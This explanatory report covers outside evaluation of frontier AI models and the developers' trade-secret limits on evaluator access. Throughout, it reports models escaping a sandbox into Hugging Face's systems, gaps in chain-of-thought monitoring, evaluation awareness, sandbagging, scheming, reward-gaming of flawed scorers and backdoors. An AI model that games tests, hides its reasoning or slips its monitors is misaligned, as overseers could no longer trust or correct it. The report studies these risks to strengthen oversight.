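# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models before and after release, and its conflict with trade secrecy

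## What independent evaluators do, and why their access touches trade secrets

In independent evaluation, organisations other than the developer test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. They also look for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run similar tests themselves, but they have a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders bring different methods. But to test well, outsiders have to see things that developers hide from their competitors.

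### One model, from training to later updates

A company trains a language model by feeding text through a very large network and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. An evaluator who can query checkpoints may see a dangerous ability appear well before training ends. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests running general benchmarks during training to notice when a model passes the previous best. Tests on a checkpoint can't establish how the finished model will behave, since later training can add abilities as well as refusals.

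A developer's staff often start using a model before customers do. During this internal deployment, the model may write the company's code or run its experiments, and people with ordinary customer accounts cannot examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only, in which case tests of public products would miss them. Evaluators at this stage assess whether an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) could do damage from inside the company, and whether the company's monitoring would catch it. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test internal models and review non-public evidence on such risks, and some evaluators began to work inside the companies.

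Before release, the evaluator gets a near-final version of the product. UK AISI uses four kinds of test. Automated question sets cover many topics quickly, and another model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give the model a practical task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

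Because deadlines are tight, the institute arranges these tests in tiers of increasing effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Manual work on a worrying result takes one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. A surprising finding in one tier triggers the next. This saves time only if the lower-tier tests rarely miss anything, and UK AISI listed whether that is true as an open scientific question.

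The hard part at every tier is elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that refusal training got in the way, or that the tester wrote a poor prompt. Evaluators therefore try better prompts, attach software tools, train the model a little on similar tasks, or break its safeguards. Even so, UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker could draw out of a model. Several of these techniques need permissions that customers do not have, so how to interpret a low score depends partly on the evaluator's access.

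After release, anyone with an account can test the model, and its capabilities keep changing. The company may add web search, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Outsiders may publish new agent software or a new way to get around safeguards, and then the same weights can do more than they could on release day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Post-deployment evaluation therefore includes repeat tests, monitoring and the investigation of incidents, which METR now lists among its work.

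### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it, and *verification* for checking whether a particular claim is true. Measuring how often a model completes a hacking exercise is evaluation, while checking a company's report of how much computing power it used in training is verification. In an *audit*, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor therefore needs a claim or a standard to audit against, and the standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage.

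*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how outside evaluators can confirm a developer's results, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. Supplying extra capacity is closer to contract work than to scrutiny. Confirming results requires the most documentation, because an evaluator rerunning a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that perfect replication may be infeasible where it depends on company-sensitive intellectual property. Evaluators who use their own methods can work with less documentation but want more freedom in how they use the model.

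Independent evaluations do not certify that a system is safe. UK AISI judged the science too immature for an evaluator to give confident assurance of safety, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and vulnerabilities.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Commercial firms typically sell their services to the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues want for-profit and nonprofit auditors to work side by side, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

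Governments run their own institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can use national-security information in their tests, which matters most for weapons and cyberattack risks. Unaffiliated researchers, at universities or on their own, mostly have the same access as the public. According to Brundage and colleagues, the same is true of most third-party assessors. In one exception, in 2024, Google paid groups from academia, civil society and business to test a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro over some weeks, and let them turn off the safety filters.

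### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator may do with the model, what the company discloses about the model, and how long the evaluator has.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send text to the model and read its output, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds the ability to fine-tune the model or see some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With white-box access, the evaluator can also see the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and can fine-tune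 the model towards any objective.

Access to log-probabilities can reveal rare dangerous answers that an evaluator might miss by sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who samples a thousand answers has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. If a single token separates the dangerous answer from the safe one, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read the one-in-a-thousand probability from one query.

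The same signal can also reveal a basic fact about the model's size, the length *h* of an internal vector. Before choosing a token, a typical language model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. However many prompts the evaluator tries, the lists of scores can vary in at most *h* independent directions, so anyone who collects enough lists can count the directions and learn *h*. Charnock and colleagues cite published work that recovers architectural details from log-probabilities. They note that activations and gradients could help a skilled attacker recover internal parameters or even weights, although a company can reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface.

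Their scheme divides information about the model into four groups: training data, the set-up in which the company deploys the model, the company's internal test results, and its safety measures. For each group, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. With training data, minimal disclosure would involve naming the topics the company excluded, while comprehensive disclosure would involve sharing the composition of its datasets and how it selects and filters them, which a competitor could copy.

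Time limits what evaluators can do with their access to a model and its documentation. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and a team with five days can make little use of a long set of documents. Extensive documentation also cannot make up for limited access to the model. For example, a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is still very hard to find from inputs and outputs alone, even for someone who has the full training dataset.

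Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels and match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's signatories commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; checkpoints; a version without refusal training; chain of thought; safety classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Activations, gradients and logits in full; fine-tuning to a custom objective; direct access to classifiers |
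| Information | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed internal test methods | Dataset contents and curation; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
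| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Level 1 is labelled "black-box", but it lets evaluators do things a customer cannot, such as query checkpoints and test the model without its refusal training or its classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs). Some evaluators have had less time than Level 1 calls for. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide Level 2 access, and wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for other readings of "appropriate".

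### What makes information a trade secret

*§1839. Definitions* (2021), in the U.S. Code, defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information, in almost any form, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

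*Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that the EU had no common definition of a trade secret until *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 2 of the directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the circles that normally deal with it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

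No office examines or registers trade secrets. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists algorithms, weights and the choice of training datasets among the things AI developers can protect as trade secrets. Lawyers differ a little on how secure this protection is. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy says that weights "potentially" qualify. *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* (Mondaq), a commentary on copying models through their outputs, treats the weights and training methods of frontier models as comfortably within the US definition. Hrdy is more doubtful about anything users can extract by simple prompting, since the company has arguably not taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

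The requirement of reasonable steps pushes companies towards confidentiality agreements. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives such agreements with business partners as its example of a reasonable step. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to a regulator, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. An AI company that showed its training methods to an evaluator without such a duty could therefore lose protection even if the evaluator told no one. A non-disclosure agreement creates the duty and gives the company a remedy, because under the US statute it is misappropriation to knowingly disclose, without the owner's consent, a secret acquired under a duty to keep it.

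Evaluators who accept a duty of confidentiality have to organise their work around it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's capabilities, its testing schedule or which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename.

Still, companies may use trade secret law to justify broader confidentiality agreements than it requires. Neither definition of a trade secret obliges a company to refuse evaluators access or to keep their conclusions confidential. A contract that protected weights and training methods but let the evaluator report a dangerous ability could satisfy the requirement of reasonable steps. Companies may have other reasons to want broader agreements, such as the risk that publishing a weakness would help attackers, but they need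 to argue for those separately.

In *Monsanto*, the justices also held that the Constitution's protection against the taking of property without compensation covers trade secrets. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute had promised Monsanto confidentiality, and breaking that promise could amount to a taking that required compensation. But disclosure took nothing from the company where the statute had warned it that the regulator might disclose or use its data. A US government therefore has good reason to settle the terms of use and disclosure before a company hands over its trade secrets.

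Testing a released product raises fewer difficulties. US law does not count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper ways to acquire a trade secret, and WIPO's summary of EU law lists observing, studying or testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways. However, according to Rutgers Law's summary of Hrdy's research, OpenAI and similar firms use their terms of use to limit users' ability to reverse engineer the models. Conflicts are sharper when evaluators seek access to unreleased models, models' internal workings or company documents, which customers never receive.

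Patents and copyright would cause less trouble here, because neither depends on secrecy. An inventor gets a patent in exchange for publishing a detailed account of the invention, so an evaluator who studies a patented method exposes nothing new. Copyright in a file doesn't depend on how many people have read it. Trade secret protection can last indefinitely, but it ends once the information becomes generally known.

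AI developers nevertheless have good reasons to prefer secrecy. Hrdy's reasons are that such things are easy to keep secret, a patent application may be published within 18 months, AI methods may not be eligible for patents, and infringement is hard to detect when the infringer's methods are also hidden. Sidney Wright, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, adds that much of a company's edge is not patentable under current US standards, including its knowledge of which approaches failed. An evaluator who reads internal research reports could learn which approaches those were. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* explains that copyright also fits weights poorly, because it protects expression but not function.

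Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model to pass the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) object in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that many proposals for secure testing protect only the model's owner. Under one of them, the owner would have to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

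### History: 2023 and 2024

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In March 2023 the team published an account of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Beth Barnes, who led the team, described ARC as a "third-party evaluator" and said the tests assessed the models' ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. The team also tested Claude 2 before its release that summer. On an early version of its home page, ARC Evals raised the possibility of one day certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards.

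ARC's access to GPT-4 was limited by the standards of the 2026 taxonomy. According to the system card, the technical document OpenAI released with the model, ARC could query several early versions but could not fine-tune them and never had the final one. The final version had improvements, such as a longer context, relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to experiment on the deployed version and do its own fine-tuning.

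METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions. In 2024 METR corrected the common impression that it had audited the models, and said it should not be credited with providing meaningful oversight.

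Government institutes were also building formal relationships with developers by then. UK AISI had been assembling its testing team since November 2023. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the institute's parent agency, wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute's access therefore still depended on the companies' willingness to give it.

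## The evaluators' case for access at every stage

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, if they tested it at all. Many of them now argue that they get access too late and see too little. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), wants outsiders to work inside the companies from training onwards. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for third-party evaluation, and a group of researchers led by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, want the same.

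The call for access at every stage grew out of a narrower one. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for white-box methods, which would help auditors understand why a model behaves as it does. By 2026 Apollo wanted to examine the developer's practices as well as the model's internals.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the final checkpoint, the version the company releases. One is that some of the worst harm could occur during internal deployment, long before release. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself without the company's knowledge, or tamper with the training of its successor. Companies are giving their models more internal work. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S.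 Senate* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, put the share of Anthropic's internal AI research led by its model Claude at 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February.

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but it is only a reason for outsiders to test earlier. Companies can arrange early tests remotely, and some have already let METR query internal models that way.

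The case for working inside the company rests more on Apollo's point that risk depends on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The same agent is more dangerous if it can reach the company's model weights and nobody checks what it does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the GovAI-led paper, explains how gaps in such checks arise. Running the best monitoring software on everything costs too much, so developers use cheap monitors widely and save the strong ones for activity they consider risky. If they sort activity badly, dangerous activity goes to a weak monitor or to none. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic. Yet the monitors that read a model's chain of thought were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

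No amount of querying the model would have revealed that gap. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to confirm that it matched the real systems, which change all the time. METR found a comparable gap in Anthropic's monitoring when one of METR's staff worked at the company for three weeks in March 2026. METR described the gap as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

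Apollo Research (2026) also warned in May that a deceptive model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could behave well in tests and differently once deployed. Passing a test would then be weaker evidence that a model is aligned. For example, if an aligned model always passes a certain test and a misaligned one fails it nine times in ten, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by ten. But if the misaligned model recognises the test and always passes, a pass doesn't change the odds.

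There is already evidence for this worry. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Over that stage, the rate at which o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Researchers could count these remarks because o3 wrote its reasoning in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what is known about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) comes from reading models' reasoning, and warns that future models may be designed without readable reasoning.

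Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that earlier access could help evaluators assess a model that recognises tests. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers cannot follow its reasoning. A finished model might meet both conditions even though an earlier version did not. Tests of intermediate checkpoints could then catch a tendency before the model learned to hide it or training obscured it. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely. It also concedes that earlier testing would not help if scheming emerges in a form nobody can detect at any point in training.

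### Why release does not end the need

A released model can keep gaining abilities, so UK AISI proposed that such gains should trigger new tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add triggers for changes on the company's side, such as new monitoring, wider permissions for agents, or evidence that a safety control has failed. These changes can invalidate some earlier results but not others. For example, if a developer loosens the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, an earlier measurement of what the model knows remains accurate, but an earlier finding that the public cannot get that knowledge from the model no longer holds.

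Customers also use models in situations that training and testing did not cover, and some problems show up only across many conversations. A model could push its users' opinions in one direction so gently that no single exchange looked odd. The GovAI-led group suggests looking for such patterns by running grader models over many transcripts and having people read a sample. An outsider with an ordinary account could not do this because they see only their own conversations.

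After an incident, an investigator may need the agents' transcripts, the version of the model involved and the systems it was running on. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Evaluators who already worked inside the company would know its systems and have their contracts in place. They would also depend less on the company to tell them that something had happened, which matters because many events that should prompt a new evaluation are visible only from inside.

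### Working inside the company

The remedy is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work within the company and have access to its systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. Within a week, on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how companies should go about it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and sets five conditions:

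1. The evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. The evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company can ask for redactions only within a limited time and to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property and security.
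4. The company does not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluators have funding that would survive them.
5. The evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own "highly privileged employees", except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories run or work for organisations that could do the embedding, so they have an interest in companies doing more of it. They signed in a personal capacity.

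The fifth condition sets the standard on which the whole position depends, that evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk staff. In the letter, this means the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees have for comparable risk assessments, along with candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues set nearly the same standard and add senior alignment researchers as a point of comparison. They also say that an evaluator who asks for more should get it unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator.

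A parity rule adapts to new systems better than a fixed list of permissions such as the Access Levels. Nobody can predict everything an evaluator will need, and a list written for this year's systems will leave out things needed to evaluate next year's. Under a parity rule, access grows whenever the company gives its own risk staff something new. The rule also makes some refusals harder to defend, since a company can't easily claim that a risk assessment doesn't require a dataset its own assessors use. But parity only gives evaluators what those assessors have, so if the company keeps poor records or never monitors some of its agents, the evaluators will lack that information too. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

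As a starting point, the GovAI-led authors want embedded evaluators to examine three aspects of how companies use AI internally:

- *Monitoring.* Evaluators would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, whether they catch harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews their warnings in time to act.
- *Security controls.* These are the sandboxes, permissions and passwords that should contain an agent even when monitoring fails. Evaluators might instruct a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox.
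- *Alignment.* Evaluators would test models during training and in use, and would ask whether today's alignment techniques are likely to work on the models of the next three, six and twelve months.

They recommend that evaluators stay continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Companies change their internal systems so often that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. One-off visits also let a company invite evaluators when it expects good results, and a regular timetable gives it time to prepare. Evaluators who stay can check whether the company fixed the problems they found. They cite American precedents for this arrangement. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest banks. Where continuous evaluation is not yet feasible, they would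 accept periodic reviews with no fixed end date, plus extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes, but only as a stopgap.

The companies have begun to act on their commitments, though unevenly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has started to receive "employee-like access", and the company aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The wording supports that reading, because if evaluators had the same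 access as employees, the company would not decide item by item what each evaluation needs.

### Testing a developer's safety claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with employee-level access try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also from Apollo, applies this to one risk: whether models ever attempt to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. It holds that a developer must be able to make four claims before it can safely continue: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests find no propensity for it, that no model attempted it during internal deployment, and that anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice any attempt.

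The claim about training best shows what black-box testing leaves out. If a scoring system has a flaw, a model can earn a high score by deceiving the scorer or hiding what it did, and reinforcement learning then makes that behaviour more likely. To assess the claim, an evaluator has to find out what the model did during training and what it was rewarded for. The table draws on Apollo's proposal for assessing training runs.

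| Evidence | What it could show | Can a black-box tester get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasoning of the finished model | Whether it attempts subversion in the evaluator's own tests | Yes, if the company shares the reasoning |
| Answers and raw reasoning of intermediate checkpoints | Whether a tendency appeared during training and later dropped out of sight | Only if the company opens its checkpoints to queries |
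| Training datasets, practice tasks and scoring rules | Whether training taught or rewarded subversion | No |
| Records of the model's attempts at those tasks | Whether it did subvert its training, and earned rewards for it | No |
| Log of the developer's interventions during training | Whether the developer trained away warning signs without removing their cause | No |

An evaluator would probably start by testing the checkpoints for signs that the model behaves well only to get through training, seeks power, or pursues long-term goals. If one of these tendencies increases halfway through the run and then disappears, the evaluator cannot tell why from the checkpoints, which show only how the model behaves in tests. The evaluator then needs to examine the training data used between the checkpoints where the change occurred. If a single faulty dataset taught the behaviour, the developer can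 probably fix it. It is more worrying if hundreds of practice tasks each mildly encouraged the behaviour, and Apollo suspects that a developer's own hurried staff would be tempted to settle for the easier diagnosis of a single faulty dataset.

When developers see alarming reasoning, they may train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. If they do this often enough, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Each correction can be sensible on its own, so evaluators can judge how much pressure the developer put on the model to look good only if they see the full log of interventions.

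Charnock, Williams and colleagues report a real case of a related fault. Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error, rewards had depended partly on the contents of a model's reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. That gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that scores well. A tester with access only to the finished model might have noticed that its reasoning looked oddly clean, but could hardly have traced this to a faulty setting in the training software.

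The claim is easier to falsify than to verify. One practice task that repeatedly rewarded a model for evading oversight would refute it, but to support it, evaluators have to search a large collection of tasks and find no such task. If one task in a hundred rewards subversion, even an evaluator who would recognise every one of them has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of finding none in a random sample of 300. Evaluators might also fail to recognise the ones they see. Apollo admits that it is unclear how to test correctly for a schemer, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one emerge outside experiments. Evaluators may often have to conclude that the evidence does not settle the claim.

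Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the first trial of the design. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and examine all four claims. For the first stage, according to the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its training interventions, its monitoring systems and time with researchers. That covers most of the table, including parts that no black-box tester could get. But if OpenAI alone decides which checkpoints are "selected" and which data is "relevant", the checkpoint on which the claim fails might not be included.

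Checking specific claims also narrows the search, because an evaluator who checks four statements about subversion may miss a problem that none of them mentions. The GovAI-led group therefore wants embedded evaluators to widen their search over time to include "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's planned work with METR leaves some room for this, since METR would set its own priorities within one large training run.

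### Whether there are enough evaluators

Few people have the skills that embedded work requires. The Frontier Model Forum calls the third-party ecosystem "relatively nascent". Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that embedded work burdens evaluators more than developers, and that evaluators may have to take staff away from pre-deployment testing and research. The trials so far support this. METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered only part of the company's monitoring. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the evaluators relied on AI tools that were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to use.

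Keeping teams the size of Apollo's permanently at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would take about 24 specialists for scheming alone. The open letter asks for several organisations at each company, covering a range of risks.

Advocates such as Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the field to grow as companies ask for more evaluations, and suggest standard contracts and shared methods to save effort in the meantime. Evaluators who stay at a company also do not have to relearn its systems on every visit. Apollo adds that one specialist team can use the same research with several developers. None of this trains new evaluators quickly. The lightest arrangement that Apollo proposes could help sooner. An evaluator writes a set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the results. This takes little of the evaluator's time on site, and developers could begin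 at once. But the evaluator cannot follow up a strange result with a new question, and has to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

The harm from this displacement depends on which work goes undone. For the risk that a model subverts its developer, the evaluators have a good case that they learn less from a week with the final checkpoint than from a week with the training records. For the risk that a customer uses the released product to plan a biological attack, the reverse is true, because the danger lies in the version on sale and its filters. Moving biosecurity testers off pre-release work would therefore be a real loss. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to other oversight, but there are too few evaluators for companies to have both in full at once. Permanent teams at every developer are therefore a later goal, and in the near term most companies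 are likely to have the periodic reviews proposed as a stopgap in the GovAI-led paper.

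## The developers' case for limits on access

Developers accept outside testing but want to limit what the testers see. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should especially protect training data and weights. Under this rule, an evaluator gets a document only if a specific test requires it, whereas the parity rule in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter gives evaluators any document that the company's own risk staff can open.

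Limiting evaluators to the access they need is ordinary security practice. A careful company gives each employee only the access their work requires, so that one stolen password or disloyal engineer exposes only a small part of its confidential information. Internal risk assessors need unusually broad access to follow a problem wherever it leads, and giving outside evaluators the same access would extend that exposure beyond the company's staff.

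### What developers protect

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Under these terms, nearly everything an evaluator learns about the company is confidential, including its techniques, research, customers and suppliers, and the terms of the contract. Unreleased models are also confidential, along with their outputs and any work an evaluator produces with them. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years for most information, but an evaluator must protect a trade secret for as long as it remains one. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

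Neither company explains item by item what harm a leak would do, but the main dangers are fairly easy to work out.

| What the developer holds | What a competitor could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Remove the refusal training and use the model unmonitored |
| Training methods and data | Skip the failed experiments and copy the mix of data that worked | Plant harmful text in the sources that supply the data |
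| Reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks and their scoring rules) | Train its own models on the same tasks | Learn which bad habits the scoring rewards by mistake, and exploit them |
| Compute figures | Estimate how much each method gains from a given amount of computing power | Little directly |
| Raw reasoning traces | Train a cheaper model to imitate the reasoning | See how the model decides to refuse, and write prompts that get round it |
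| Security arrangements and safeguards | Copy the good ideas | Find gaps in the monitoring and routes to the weights |
| Customer data | Learn what the customers are building, and approach them | Commit fraud, or break into the customers' own systems |

Someone who copies the weights has the finished product, and the owner cannot recall the copy or see what people do with it. This can happen even if the evaluator is honest. Charnock and colleagues warn in the GovAI-led paper on embedded work that an attacker who compromised an evaluator's remote access might be able to steal weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. One evaluator, METR (2026), disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March, though the key worked only for public models.

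Raw reasoning traces are valuable because of distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. The weaker model can learn how to solve a hard problem from the full working, but learns very little from the answer alone. But evaluators also need the traces to catch sandbagging and scheming, and OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to them for its tests of GPT-5.

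Some of the most valuable secrets are short. Suppose that ten training methods look promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test at full scale. A company that tests them in random order will spend $55 million on average by the time it has tested the right one. A competitor that hears which one worked spends $10 million. A ban on copying files would not protect this secret, because an evaluator could remember it.

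### What evaluators learn by accident

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as a research plan or a description of how the company uses agents to write code. Tacit knowledge is the know-how people use at work but may never have put into words. Charnock and colleagues' examples include how engineers approach security problems, improve the performance of agents and understand the weaknesses of their systems. A company can't withhold know-how from an evaluator who works beside its engineers for four months as easily as it can delete a number from a document. It would also struggle to prove later that a competitor's better idea came from what the evaluator learned.

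Remote testers see only what the developer sends them, while evaluators on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or notice a system outside the scope of their review. Employees also tend to tell on-site evaluators more in casual conversation than they would in a formal answer, and may mention concerns they have not raised with management.

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some of what evaluators learn will reach competitors, according to two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One precaution under discussion in October was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols.

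An evaluator could give away a secret by accident. For example, a conscientious evaluator who has seen a new training technique cause a strange side effect at one company will ask the next company whether it has checked for that side effect. The question alone suggests that a competitor uses the technique.

Engineers already move between AI companies and take what they know with them. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to join a competitor. This is a good argument when an evaluator works with one developer, but it is weaker when one specialist team serves several, which is how Apollo hopes to make better use of scarce expertise. Such a team would learn the secrets of all its clients and keep returning to each of them, whereas an engineer who changes jobs takes one company's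 secrets to one competitor.

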